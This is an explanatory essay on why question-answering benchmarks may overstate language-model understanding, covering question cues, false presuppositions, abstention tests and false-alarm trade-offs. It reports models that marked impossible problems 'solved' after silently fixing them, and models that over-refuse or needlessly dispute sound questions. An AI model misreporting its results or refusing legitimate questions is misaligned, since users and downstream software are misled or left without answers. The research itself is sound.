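# Why question-answering benchmarks overstate what language models understand

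## What question-answering benchmarks test, and the argument against them

A question-answering (QA) benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, often with a text to read, that researchers use to score language models. The score is usually a percentage. Developers publish these scores when they release a model, and readers tend to take them as a measure of how well the model reads, reasons or understands long documents in general.

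In a question-answering benchmark, someone has already thought of what to ask. The question shows that there is something to find and often gives a good hint of where to look. A person who opens a stack of records at work may have neither piece of information. Critics of the format infer that a model can score well on a benchmark and still do poorly on the same material when it isn't given a question. This criticism is separate from the better-known one that models can answer leaked test items from memory, whatever the format.

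### The parts of an item

A benchmark consists of items, each with a question and a reference answer that only the grader sees. Items that test reading also have a passage, the text the question is about, and some items have options, a short list of candidate answers. The evidence is the part of the passage a reader needs to reach the answer. *QA Dataset Explosion* (Rogers, Gardner and Augenstein, 2021), a survey of the field, describes benchmarks that supply one document, others that supply a collection in which the model must find the right document, and others that supply no text, so the model has to rely on what it learned in training.

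An invented example shows how much can hang on the form of the question. A building manager keeps this maintenance log for one lift:

- **2 March.** Monthly inspection. Brake linings at minimum thickness. Ordered new ones.
- **9 March.** Cleaned the door tracks on all floors.
- **12 March.** Fitted the new brake linings.
- **16 March.** Replaced a lamp in the car.
- **19 March.** Supplier rang. Our brake linings have not shipped yet. Expect them in April.
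- **23 March.** Tested the emergency phone. Working.

The entries of 12 and 19 March conflict, although no single entry looks odd. The linings can't have been fitted before they left the supplier. Perhaps the mechanic used a spare set, or recorded the work on the wrong lift's page. Either way, somebody should check the brakes.

A test builder could turn this log into a multiple-choice item: "Which entry conflicts with the entry of 12 March? (a) 9 March, door tracks; (b) 16 March, lamp; (c) 19 March, brake linings; (d) 23 March, emergency phone." The reference answer is (c). The builder could also ask an open question: "Which two entries about the brake linings conflict?" Or the builder could give the model the log with the instruction "Say what, if anything, needs attention."

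The multiple-choice item reveals that a conflict exists and that one half of it is the entry of 12 March. Only one option concerns the same part of the lift, so a reader could pick it without comparing any dates. The open question does not identify the conflicting entries, but it still reveals the conflict and its subject, and a search for "brake linings" cuts six entries to three. The remaining task is mostly locating, which means finding the evidence for a stated question. The bare instruction requires noticing, which means recognising that something in a text matters when no question points to it. It also requires some organising, or combining scattered pieces of a text into one connected account, because the conflict appears only when the reader compares the order, the fitting and the delay. The words "if anything" allow for the possibility that the log is in order, so a model can also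 fail by raising a false alarm, a report of a problem that does not exist.

### Formats and scoring

In span extraction, the model has to pick out the stretch of words in a passage that answers a question. The best-known example is SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), which has 107,785 questions on 536 Wikipedia articles. In one passage, precipitation "falls under gravity". The question is "What causes precipitation to fall?" and the reference answer is "gravity".

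Rajpurkar and colleagues scored answers in two ways, both of which ignore punctuation and articles. Exact match gives credit only if the model's answer is identical to a reference answer. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. If *P* is the share of the model's words that appear in the reference answer, and *R* the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the model's, then

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

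Suppose the reference answer is "monsoon trough" and the model returns "movement of the monsoon trough". After the grader removes "the", two of the model's four remaining words match, so *P* is 0.5. Both reference words appear, so *R* is 1 and F1 is 0.67. The exact match score is zero. If an item has several reference answers, the grader keeps the highest F1 for that item, then averages over all items. People also disagree about where an answer should begin and end. Human answers on the SQuAD test set scored 86.8% on F1 but only 77.0% on exact match.

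Span answers are easy to grade, but they limit the range of questions. Rogers and colleagues point out that this format makes it hard to ask about an author's intentions or about anything the text leaves unstated.

Multiple choice removes that restriction, since the correct option need not appear in the passage. Scoring only requires counting correct picks and comparing their share with chance, which is 25% for four options. But the format also changes the task, as *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) sets out formally. When a model answers freely, it receives a question *Q* and produces a response *R*, and the grader checks whether *R* belongs to the set of all correct answers to *Q*. In multiple choice, the model receives *Q* together with one correct answer *a* and several wrong ones, and the grader checks only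 whether the model picked *a*. The model therefore only has to tell a correct answer from wrong ones, which is often easier than producing one.

Free answers come closest to the way people use language models, but they are the hardest to grade because one correct answer can take many forms. Human graders are slow and expensive, and word-overlap scores penalise good paraphrases. A second language model can act as judge, but Chandak and colleagues found that its reliability depends a good deal on whether it is given the reference answer. They measured agreement with a rule-based grader on a set of mathematics problems, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. DeepSeek v3, a large model, reached 0.72 when it judged answers without a reference. When it only had to decide whether an answer matched the reference, it reached 0.98, and a model several hundred times smaller reached 0.97 on the same task.

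So free answers are now practical to grade if there is a reference answer to match. The lift log's open question has one. For "say what, if anything, needs attention", the builder must first decide what a good reply contains, and how to grade a reply that mentions the conflict among five imaginary problems. That difficulty gives builders a reason to prefer questions with one short answer. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 81.3% used exact matching for at least part of their scoring. Only 17.1% used a model as judge, and 13.0% used human ratings.

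### Where the questions come from

The oldest way to build a large reading benchmark is to show people a passage and pay them to write questions about it. SQuAD's crowdworkers spent about four minutes on each paragraph, wrote up to five questions and highlighted the answers. Rajpurkar and colleagues urged them to use their own words and disabled copy-and-paste. Even so, a writer who has just read the answer tends to reuse its vocabulary and grammar in the question, and a system can exploit that overlap by matching words.

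Other benchmarks therefore use questions from people who do not know the answer. *Natural Questions* (Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues, 2019) pairs each of a set of real Google queries with a Wikipedia page from the top search results. An annotator marked the answer on the page, or "null" if the page had none. *TyDi QA* (Clark, Choi and colleagues, 2020) covers 11 languages and collected questions from people who saw only the first 100 characters of an article, which were meant to make them curious. A prompt that began "Apple is a fruit" might lead someone to ask what disease Steve Jobs died of. The team then searched for a suitable article for each question. Depending on the language, 46% to 82% of the questions had no answer in the article they found.

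In 2020 Clark and colleagues observed that models had mostly solved the benchmarks whose question writers had seen the answer, while those whose writers had not seen it remained largely unsolved. Asai and Choi (2020), in *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA*, traced the difficulty to choosing the right paragraph and judging whether the document held an answer at all. When they supplied the paragraph and told the models when to decline to answer, existing models easily beat a human annotator. Part of the gap also comes from the questions themselves, because real queries are messy. Rogers and colleagues cite an estimate that nearly half of the Natural Questions are ambiguous.

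A third source is automatic generation. In the simplest version, called a cloze test, a program deletes a word from a sentence and the model has to restore it. Programs can also fill templates from a database. More recently, benchmark builders have turned to language models, and 31.2% of the benchmarks in the review by Bean and colleagues included model-generated material.

### Asking to learn and asking to probe

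These recipes reflect two reasons for asking a question. In *Evaluation Paradigms in Question Answering*, Rodriguez and Boyd-Graber name them after two English universities. In the Cranfield paradigm, which descends from Cyril Cleverdon's comparisons of library card indexes at Cranfield, the asker wants information and knows less than the answerer, and a good system satisfies its users. In the Manchester paradigm, named after Alan Turing's university, the asker already knows the answer and wants to find out how capable the answerer is, as a quizmaster or an examiner does.

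Natural Questions follows the Cranfield paradigm, while SQuAD falls awkwardly between the Cranfield and Manchester paradigms. SQuAD's question writers knew the answers, as examiners do, but they wrote quickly and without an examiner's care to rule out shortcuts. Rodriguez and Boyd-Graber attribute the shortcuts that researchers later found in the dataset to that haste.

The distinction between the two paradigms explains a good deal about why benchmarks differ, but in both, a person rather than the model works out what to ask. A Cranfield user has already noticed a gap in their own knowledge and put it into words, and a Manchester examiner has already decided what is worth asking about the passage.

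### A benchmark of 2026

*LongBench Pro* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models handle long documents, and is a good example of current practice. It has 1,500 items in English and Chinese, with documents of 8,000 to 256,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Several leading models drafted questions, reference answers and the reasoning behind them. Human annotators then checked the answers, chose the best draft and corrected it where necessary. When the team audited 300 finished items, 97.3% had fully correct answers.

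The scoring is more varied than in older benchmarks. Some tasks are multiple choice. For tasks that ask a model to put events in order, the grader counts how many pairs are in the correct order. Answers with several components are scored with F1, which penalises incorrect extra components. Half of a summary's score is based on how close it is in meaning to a reference summary, and half on how much the wording overlaps.

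Some of the 25 tasks closely resemble the work that critics find missing. One asks the model to restore a timeline, and another asks it to find contradictory segments anywhere in a document, as in the lift log example but on a far larger scale. But every prompt describes the task, specifies the form of the answer and gives an example of the output, so a model doing the contradiction task has to search a lot of text but doesn't have to work out that it should look for contradictions.

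### Whether the score supports the claim

Every test leaves something out, which is a fault only when someone draws a conclusion that the test doesn't support. Psychologists use the term "construct validity" for the degree to which a score supports the claim that people make from it. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that the "construct" is the thing of interest, such as reading comprehension, which nobody can measure directly the way they can measure height.

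Builders often leave this undefended. Bean and colleagues found that 53.4% of the benchmark papers they reviewed offered evidence of construct validity. Most papers did define what they set out to measure, but in nearly half of those cases the definition was contested. (Some researchers want to settle what comprehension consists of before anyone writes a question.)

One standard check is convergence. If several benchmarks measure the same ability, models that do well on one should do well on the others. This check is of little use against critics of the question format, who hold that it leaves out a large part of the ability. If every benchmark in the comparison comes with stated questions, their scores can agree perfectly even if they all omit the same part. A more relevant check is content validity, which is whether a test covers all the important parts of the ability.

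### The argument

Their case comes down to four premises and a conclusion.

1. A stated question implies that an answer exists.
2. The wording of the question, and the options if there are any, carry information about the answer and about where it lies.
3. Many real uses of language models require noticing, locating and organising without that help.
4. Skill with the help does not guarantee skill without it.

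*Conclusion:* a benchmark score overstates a model's understanding if people read it as covering the unaided task.

Whether the conclusion applies depends on how the score is used. A search tool's users always arrive with a question, so its developer can use the score as a measure of how well a model answers stated questions. The conclusion applies when a developer offers the same score as evidence that a model can be left to review a maintenance log unsupervised.

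The easiest premise to accept is that a question implies an answer, although benchmark builders can include unanswerable questions, such as the "null" items in Natural Questions. The lift log is an example of how a question's wording and answer options give information away, but experiments are needed to measure how much models benefit from these cues.

The claim about real uses is harder to assess. In *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities*, Miller and Tang (2025) categorized the hundred most common work tasks in a record of over four million prompts to Claude, Anthropic's model. Reviewing work, which includes finding faults and suggesting improvements, was part of 58.9% of that use by their weighted measure, yet they found no widely adopted benchmark for it. This is suggestive, but the category is broad. It includes requests in which the user specifies what to look for,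 such as their example of reviewing an email "for tone and clarity".

OpenAI's GDPval tests models on professional tasks from 44 occupations. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) concede in *GDPval* that their prompts give the full context, whereas people at work often have to find out what to work on. But the professionals who graded the tasks rated 89% of them as well specified, meaning that the instructions were about as clear as they would expect in practice. This suggests that plenty of real work does come with a clear question. The premise is only that many uses of language models don't, and that still seems right.

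Patwardhan and colleagues ran a small experiment on the last premise, that skill with help does not guarantee skill without it. They cut the prompts to an average of 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where in the files to find the data. GPT-5 did worse and struggled in particular to work out the context. But the cuts also removed instructions about format and method, so the drop cannot be attributed only to the missing pointers.

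*EnigmaForge* (Eisner, 2026) provides a cleaner comparison. It tested 25 models on logic puzzles buried in old documents, sometimes with the question stated and sometimes without. Most models scored between 9 and 37 points higher when they had the question, but Grok-4.6 did equally well either way, and GPT-6 Sol scored 14 points higher without it. These exceptions are consistent with the premise, which is only that doing well with the question stated doesn't guarantee doing well without it. But because the effect of stating the question varies between models, subtracting a fixed number of points from every model's score would not correct for it.

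## Questions that take an answer for granted

A presupposition is something a question takes for granted. The lift log question "Which two entries about the brake linings conflict?" presupposes that two entries conflict.

The question *Which Linguist Invented the Lightbulb?*, the title of a 2021 paper by Kim, Pavlick and colleagues, presupposes that a linguist invented the lightbulb. In January 2021, Google answered it with "Thomas Edison", and Bing gave 1896 as the year Marie Curie discovered uranium, which she did not discover. Any name or year would have been a bad answer to these questions, because it would imply that the mistaken assumption was true.

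Presuppositions are easy to miss because the speaker doesn't assert them. They also survive negation: "I don't like my sister" implies that the speaker has a sister just as much as "I like my sister" does. Linguists have listed the words and constructions that tend to carry them, which they call triggers. Kim and colleagues worked with six, of which three matter most for questions:

- **Question words.** "Who did Jane talk to?" presupposes that Jane talked to someone.
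- **Definite descriptions**, usually phrases with "the". "When did the mechanic fix the door fault?" presupposes that there was a door fault.
- **Factive verbs**, such as "discover", "find out" and "prove". "When did astronomers discover that the sun rotates?" presupposes that it rotates.

The other three triggers are possessives ("Fred's sister"), time clauses ("when the murderer escaped") and counterfactuals ("if I had a dog"). Question words are the hardest for a benchmark builder to avoid, since nearly every item contains one.

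Some presuppositions don't depend on any particular word. A Reddit user asked how martial artists punch through cement blocks without breaking their hands. The question makes sense only if the blocks are strong, but according to the most popular reply, they aren't.

### Why a question may have no answer

Benchmarks often put a single label, "unanswerable", on questions that fail for quite different reasons. Three of these are easy to confuse.

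A question can rest on a false premise. Asai and Choi found "what harry potter movie came out in 2008" among the real Google queries in Natural Questions. No Harry Potter film came out that year, because the studio had moved the sixth one to 2009. Searching more documents won't turn up a title, and the helpful reply is to correct the premise.

A benchmark can pair a sound question with a text that doesn't answer it. Another query asked when the second season of *This Is Us* came out on DVD. The answer is 11 September 2018, but the Wikipedia page supplied with the question doesn't give it. A good reader would say so and look elsewhere.

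Or there may be too little information to decide. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, give the example of a dog owner whose vet has prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram, and who asks how much to give. The dose is 50 mg for a 10 kg dog and 150 mg for a 30 kg dog. Only the owner can supply the weight, so the model should ask for it or explain the calculation. (Some newer tests let the model ask.)

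A missing answer doesn't show that a question has a false premise. One of the unanswerable questions that Kim and colleagues studied was where to buy a Japanese dwarf flying squirrel, which presupposes that someone sells them. The Wikipedia page doesn't mention any sellers, but that doesn't show that there are none. Kim and colleagues therefore call such a presupposition "unverifiable", meaning that the page neither states nor implies it.

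### How common these questions are

Kim and colleagues examined 100 unanswerable questions from Natural Questions that began with a question word. Two annotators agreed that an unverifiable presupposition explained 30 of them. One was about the stock symbol of Mars, the confectionery company, which has none because its shares aren't publicly traded. Questions that begin with a question word make up about 69% of the benchmark's development set, so the team estimated that unverifiable presuppositions account for roughly 21% of all its unanswerable questions. This estimate is rough because agreement between the annotators was only moderate.

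In *CREPE*, Yu, Min and colleagues (2022) looked for false presuppositions in about 8,400 questions from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Annotators read each question beside its most upvoted reply and marked a false presupposition if the reply corrected one. They found false presuppositions in 25% of the questions. Some are obvious, such as the assumption that power plants store current. Others are hidden in the reasoning, as when one person asked how anything ever moves if every action has an equal and opposite reaction, wrongly assuming that both forces act on the same object.

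The share of questions with false presuppositions depends heavily on who is asking and what counts as one. Another team found them in only 10% of questions from the same forum, because it left out cases where the reply only partly rejected the assumption. By Yu and colleagues' definition, fewer than 5% of Natural Questions items contain one, probably because the dataset's builders filtered the queries aggressively. In *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) labelled 100 questions from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs, and found false presuppositions in about 13%. With a sample that small, the true share could easily be anywhere from 8% to 21%.

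Even the low estimates are well above the share in a benchmark like the original SQuAD, which is zero because every question has an answer in the passage.

### How much it helps to know that there is an answer

In 2020 Asai and Choi measured this help. They gave two hints to ETC, which was then one of the best systems on Natural Questions. The first was the right paragraph, and the second was the answer type: a short answer, only a paragraph-length one, or none.

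| What the system received | F1 on short answers |
|---|---|
| The question and the whole page | 57.4 |
| Also the right paragraph | 62.4 |
| Also the answer type | 62.5 |
| Both | 68.3 |

A single human annotator scored 57.5. The unaided system was level with the annotator, and the two hints together put it almost 11 points ahead. The comparison is uneven because the annotator had to work from the whole page without being told whether it held an answer. The combined labels of 25 annotators scored 75.7, higher than the system even with both hints.

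The systems of 2020 are obsolete, but the experiment shows what an ordinary reading benchmark leaves out. A SQuAD item supplies a single paragraph and guarantees that it contains an answer, so every model gets both hints. The model only has to pick out the right words, which systems could already do well. Deciding whether there was an answer was a separate skill, and it affected the score about as much as finding the paragraph.

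### Newer tests

AbstentionBench is the broadest test of this skill. Kirichenko and colleagues collected more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets and sorted them by the reason a model should abstain. Besides false premises and missing details, the reasons include answers that nobody knows, matters of opinion, answers that have changed since the model's training, and questions whose intent is unclear. They also made new questions from mathematics and science benchmarks by deleting everything before the final question, so a word problem might become "How many apples are left?" Their main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. Replies that pointed out the problem or expressed uncertainty counted as abstaining.

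The 20 models did well on questions with no known answer but much worse on the rest. Larger models were hardly better than small ones. Surprisingly, training a model to reason step by step made it worse at abstaining. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less often on average than the models they were built from, even on mathematics, and often invented details missing from the questions.

These models dated from 2025 or earlier and included GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) tested a somewhat later group that included GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They took about 13,000 true, false and mixed claims on health, science and general knowledge, and turned each into five prompts. The prompts ranged from a neutral question, through one that hinted at belief in the claim, to a demand for an article supporting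 it with citations. Switching reasoning on raised overall accuracy by 2 to 11 points, but the models still failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims. With the most insistent prompts, the range was 37% to 70%. Some of those failures may reflect instruction-following, because a model can write a one-sided article on request without accepting the claim as true.

Reasoning thus lowered scores in one study and raised them in the other. One explanation is that it makes models more decisive. Sathyanathan and colleagues found that models gave fewer neutral replies with reasoning switched on. This helps when a claim is simply false and the model can identify it as false, but hurts when the right response is to withhold judgment. On mixed claims, where only a neutral reply counted as correct, reasoning cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 18.5% to 5.0%. Accuracy fell for four of the six models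 and rose slightly for both Qwen models.

The most recent of these tests, Yang and Wang's *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem* (2026), gave 14 models 30 pairs of mechanics problems. Each pair had a valid version and an impossible one that differed in a single number or assumption. In one pair, a beam rests on a bed that can push it up but can't hold it down, and the loads make its left end rise by 3.49 mm. The gauge reading in the valid version agrees with this, but in the impossible version it shows the same end moving down by 2.84 mm. Yang and Wang checked every answer with two independent solution methods. The prompt didn't warn the models that a problem might be flawed, and they had to finish with a status of "solved" or "cannot solve".

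Three models, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra and GPT-5.6-Sol, rejected all 30 impossible problems. Older and smaller models did far worse, with Opus 4.8 rejecting seven and Haiku 4.5 two. Models that solved more valid problems did not necessarily reject more impossible ones. On a separate set of 25 valid problems, Opus 4.8 solved 19 and GPT-5.5 solved 16, but GPT-5.5 rejected 28 of the impossible problems.

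The perfect scores count against the critics because they show that some current models can work on a problem without assuming it has a solution. However, the status options always included "cannot solve", which gave the models a mild hint.

### Failing to see a flaw or failing to report it

Three other recent models, Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, together missed 12 of their 90 impossible problems. In all 12 replies the model stated the flaw, but in 11 it then answered a corrected version of the problem and reported the original as "solved". Fable 5.1, for example, wrote that the gauge reading contradicted the beam model, set the reading aside and solved the rest.

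It is hard to call this a failure of understanding. An engineer who read the whole reply would learn about the bad reading and still get a sensible answer, which is arguably better than a bare refusal. But in five of the 11 replies the correction appeared only in the prose, so software that read only the status would have passed the numbers on as the solution to the original problem. Eight of the 12 misses came from the same type of beam problem, where ignoring one odd reading is natural, so the pattern may be less common elsewhere.

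Weaker models did fail to understand. In 14 of its 30 impossible problems, Sonnet 5 ran a check that should have exposed the flaw but drew the wrong conclusion from the result. In the beam problem, it took the gauge reading as proof that the end had stayed down. Haiku 4.5 didn't check and based its answer on the bad number.

Yang and Wang then changed the form of the reply. They ran four Anthropic models again, with "flawed" in place of "cannot solve" and a space to name the defect. On the same problems with the original form, Opus 5 rejected 12 of the 30 impossible versions and Opus 4.8 rejected nine. With the new form, both rejected all 30. (Opus 5 had rejected between 23 and 29 in earlier runs with the original form, so a single run is a shaky basis for ranking models.)

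For Opus 5, the jump may mean that the model had already detected the flaws but lacked a way to report them. But in most of its earlier misses, Opus 4.8 had not mentioned the flaw, so the new form probably prompted a check that it would otherwise have skipped. A box for defects signals that there may be some, which restores some of the help that a test without warnings is meant to remove.

Studies of what models write while reasoning have had equally mixed results. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, gave five small reasoning models mathematics problems with flaws such as missing or ambiguous conditions, and told them to reply "I don't know" if a problem was unsolvable. The models did so only 17% to 54% of the time. The team then interrupted the reasoning at various points and asked for an immediate answer. On more than half of the problems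 where a model had run out of space before answering, it correctly replied "I don't know" at one or more of the interruptions.

This suggests that the models had some uncertainty that their final answers didn't show. But interrupting a model repeatedly also gives it several chances to say "I don't know" by luck, as Liu and colleagues recognised. They therefore asked the models to explain why the problem was unanswerable, and many of the explanations were correct. However, this request revealed that the problem had a flaw, so a model could look for the flaw then even if it had missed it before. The explanations are therefore weak evidence of what the models had detected on their own.

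On factual claims, doubt and error tend to occur together. Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 cases in which a model had supported a false claim. The reasoning expressed uncertainty in 57% of them, and in most of those the model then made small factual mistakes that carried through to the conclusion. In such cases the model expressed doubt but didn't identify the problem, so giving it a better way to report problems wouldn't be enough.

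Scoring probably explains some of models' tendency to answer these questions rather than abstain. Suppose a benchmark gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A model with a 10% chance of guessing right scores 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining, so guessing is always the better strategy. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that training that rewards checkable answers also discourages abstention. They had copies of one series of models from each stage of training, and those models abstained less after the stage that used such rewards.

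### Adding unanswerable questions

The obvious remedy is to include questions that have no answer and give credit for abstaining. SQuAD 2.0 (2018) did this with unanswerable questions that crowdworkers wrote to look answerable. "None of the above" options serve the same purpose in multiple-choice tests. Current models handle unanswerable questions fairly well. *SAGE-QA* (2026) reports that leading models wrongly answered 8.5% to 11.3% of its unanswerable questions, while open-weight models without extra training answered 29% to 51%. Fine-tuning the open-weight models reduced these errors and also made the models less likely to abstain when a question had an answer.

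A model may learn to recognise the style of unanswerable questions rather than check whether an answer exists. Asai and Choi trained a classifier that was given only the question, without any text to search for an answer. On Natural Questions, it correctly judged whether a question was answerable 72.7% of the time, compared with 58.9% for always choosing the more common label. The wording of some questions showed that they were unanswerable. For example, one contained the words "which of the following", left over from a multiple-choice test, but the options were missing.

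SQuAD 2.0 was harder to predict from the question alone, with the question-only classifier scoring 63% against 50% for guessing. But accuracy rose to 94% with the paragraph. Crowdworkers often made a question unanswerable by changing a name or adding a contradictory fact, and a good system could spot the mismatch because it had only one short paragraph to compare.

In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) compared two newer sources of questions. SelfAware draws its answerable and unanswerable questions from different places, while CREPE draws both from the same forum. Wagner measured how often a simple word-counting program ranked a random unanswerable question above a random answerable one, where guessing would score 0.5. The program scored 0.87 on SelfAware and only 0.59 on CREPE. A model could therefore do well on SelfAware largely by recognising a philosophical tone.

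Models that learn to detect unanswerable questions from one dataset don't do it as well on others. In *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025) trained a classifier on one dataset and tested it on others, where its performance fell by 30.2% on average.

A better approach is to build matched pairs. *UAQFact* (Tan, Shao and colleagues, 2025) contains almost 7,000 unanswerable questions and as many answerable ones, generated from the same templates. One question asks which city Erfurt was twinned with from 1957 to 1962, and its partner asks about 1971 to 1976. Erfurt's first twinning began in 1971, so the first question has no answer, but its wording doesn't reveal this. Yang and Wang's mechanics problems work the same way. Matched pairs require the model to determine whether an answer exists, but the question still specifies what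 to look for.

### The cost of doubting every premise

Developers can also tell a model to check a question's assumptions before it answers. Wagner tried this with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, on questions from CREPE. With an ordinary prompt, it never explicitly challenged a false premise. When told to point out false assumptions, it challenged 74% of them, but it also challenged 57% of the sound questions. One of its answers wrongly stated that Neosporin, an antibiotic ointment, is not an antibiotic. Another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, objected to 76% of the false premises and 78% of the sound ones. The instruction made both models object more often but did not make them better at distinguishing false premises from sound ones.

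Wang and colleagues found the same trade-off in larger experiments. They graded replies from 1 to 5, where 5 meant a clear and accurate correction if the question had a false premise, and a direct answer with no needless objection if it didn't. The table shows averages calculated from their results for Gemini-3-Flash answering questions about cancer without outside sources. The last column shows the average if 13% of questions have a false premise, as in their WildChat sample.

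| Method | False premise | Sound question | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 2.19 | 5.00 | 4.63 |
| Look for a false premise first | 4.70 | 1.21 | 1.66 |
| Instructions tuned on false-premise questions only | 4.90 | 2.56 | 2.86 |
| Instructions tuned on both kinds | 3.01 | 4.89 | 4.65 |

A benchmark made up only of false-premise questions would rank answering directly last. In ordinary use, looking for a false premise first would be by far the worst choice, and it would do better than answering directly only if about 60% of questions had one. Cancer patients may well hold more mistaken beliefs than the average chatbot user, but probably not enough to put one in 60% of their questions. When the model could search the web, looking for a false premise first instead scored 2.14 and 4.96, almost the same as answering directly.

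The fault lies mainly in the fact-checking. When Wang and colleagues gave Gemini-3-Flash individual presuppositions from the cancer questions to check, it correctly rejected 93 of 100 false ones but accepted only 38 of 116 true ones. Their prompt allowed only "true" or "false" as a reply, with no option for claims the model couldn't confirm, and it usually answered "false" to those. As in the flying squirrel example, the model mistakenly treated missing evidence as evidence against the claim.

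A test of abstention therefore needs two error rates: the share of unanswerable questions that the model answers anyway, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of sound questions that it refuses or disputes. Either rate is easy to bring to zero by itself. For example, a model that refuses everything never answers an unanswerable question. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) used a selection from AbstentionBench in which 44.7% of the questions were unanswerable. A model that always abstained would have perfect recall on those questions but would be wrong on the other 55.3%.

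Real models differ in this way too. In Tan and colleagues' English tests, GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini refused almost the same share of unanswerable questions, 85.7% and 85.1%. But GPT-4 also refused 22% of the answerable ones, and GPT-4o-mini refused 42%. An on-device model in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) had the opposite problem. It refused only 0.7% of sound questions, but it invented answers to 69% of questions with a false premise.

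A test with matched pairs can combine the two rates by giving credit only when the model solves the valid version and rejects the flawed one. Yang and Wang's new reply form looks less effective by this measure. With the form, Opus 4.8 rejected 30 flawed problems instead of nine, but it solved fewer of the valid ones and got both halves right in only 19 pairs. Sonnet 5.5 rejected 30 instead of 27, but the number of pairs it got fully right fell from 26 to 25.

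## Cues in the question that show where to look

A question that has an answer usually also helps the reader find it. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *DetectBench*, quote an item from SQuAD: "To whom did the Virgin Mary allegedly appear in 1858 in Lourdes France?" The passage describes a grotto at Lourdes "where the Virgin Mary reputedly appeared to Saint Bernadette Soubirous in 1858". The question contains four kinds of cue:

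- **Shared words.** "Appear" in the question matches "appeared" in the evidence.
- **Answer type.** "To whom" asks for a person, so the reader can skip sentences that don't mention one.
- **Named entities**, which are the names of particular people, places or organisations. "Virgin Mary" and "Lourdes" are rarer than ordinary words, so they rule out more of the text.
- **Dates.** Very few sentences are likely to contain "1858".

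Names and dates are the easiest cues to use when the text repeats them, but they can help even when it doesn't. Unlike a program that only matches words, a reader who knows some geography can connect "Lourdes" in the question with "a town in the Pyrenees" in the text.

### What a cue is worth

One way to measure a cue is by how far it narrows the search. Suppose a text has 200 passages and the evidence is equally likely to be in any of them. A keyword from the question occurs in four passages, including the right one. The reader now has to check four passages instead of 200, so the keyword has narrowed the search by a factor of 50. Information theory measures this in bits, where one bit halves the number of possibilities:

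log₂(200 / 4) = log₂(50) ≈ 5.6 bits.

Picking out one passage from 200 takes log₂(200), or about 7.6 bits of information. The keyword supplies almost three-quarters of that by narrowing the choice to four passages, and the reader supplies the other two bits by choosing among them.

Several cues together can be worth less than the sum of their separate values. A date that occurs in ten of the 200 passages is worth 4.3 bits by itself, but it adds nothing if all four passages with the keyword also contain the date. The answer type is usually a weak cue by this measure. If half of the passages mention a person, "who" is worth one bit, though it helps more with picking out the answer once the reader has found the passage.

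A keyword narrows the search more when the answer needs two pieces of evidence and both contain it. Narrowing 200 passages to four cuts the possible pairs from 19,900 to six, a reduction of 11.7 bits. In the lift log, "brake linings" cuts the possible pairs of entries from 15 to three, or 2.3 bits. The instruction "Say what, if anything, needs attention" contains no keyword that narrows the search. But if the evidence uses different words from the question, a reader who relies on a keyword will start with the wrong passages.

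### Scores with part of the item missing

Cues are harder to measure in a real benchmark, where nobody has counted the passages that each word would rule out. An early method was the partial-input baseline, the score a model reaches when part of the item, such as the question or the passage, is missing. In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) argued that every reading benchmark should publish these scores, and calculated them for five popular ones. They replaced either the question with a random one or the passage with gibberish that still contained the candidate answers.

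| Benchmark | Whole item | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (F1) | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |
| CNN | 77.8% | 25.6% | 38.3% |
| Who-did-What | 67.0% | 41.8% | 52.2% |
| Children's Book Test, missing verbs | 52.5% | 55.7% | 36.0% |

The Children's Book Test and Who-did-What are cloze tests. The Children's Book Test removes a word from the sentence that follows a 20-sentence extract. When the missing word was a verb, the model did slightly better without the extract. Who-did-What removes a person's name from a news article and supplies another article about the same events. A model that was never given the right question still picked the correct name more than half the time, perhaps because it had learned which people tend to be in the news. On bAbI, a set of 20 artificial tasks, a model given only the passage scored above 50% on 14 of them.

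SQuAD and CNN did well in Kaushik and Lipton's tests. CNN's builders had replaced every name with a code, so a model couldn't use what it had learned about particular people, and the researchers thought this might explain CNN's result.

A good result on this test shows that a model needs both the question and the passage, but the question may still contain cues, as the Lourdes item does. SQuAD's question-only score was bound to be low because the answers are taken from the passage, which was gibberish. The passage-only score is more informative but hard to interpret. Part of the gap between 14.8 and 79.1 is unavoidable, since nobody can answer a question they haven't seen. The rest comes from the question helping the model find the answer, and the baseline can't separate the two.

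### Evidence chosen with the wrong question

An experiment in *Sentinel* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to separating them. Sentinel is a program that shortens a document before a language model reads it. A small model processes the document together with a question, and a simple classifier scores each sentence using the small model's attention, which is the weight it gives to each part of its input. Sentinel then passes the highest-scoring sentences that fit within a set length to a larger model, which answers the question.

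The team took 100 questions from Qasper, a collection of questions about research papers, and allowed only 256 tokens of evidence for each. The larger model always received the question it had to answer, and only the text that guided the selection of evidence changed.

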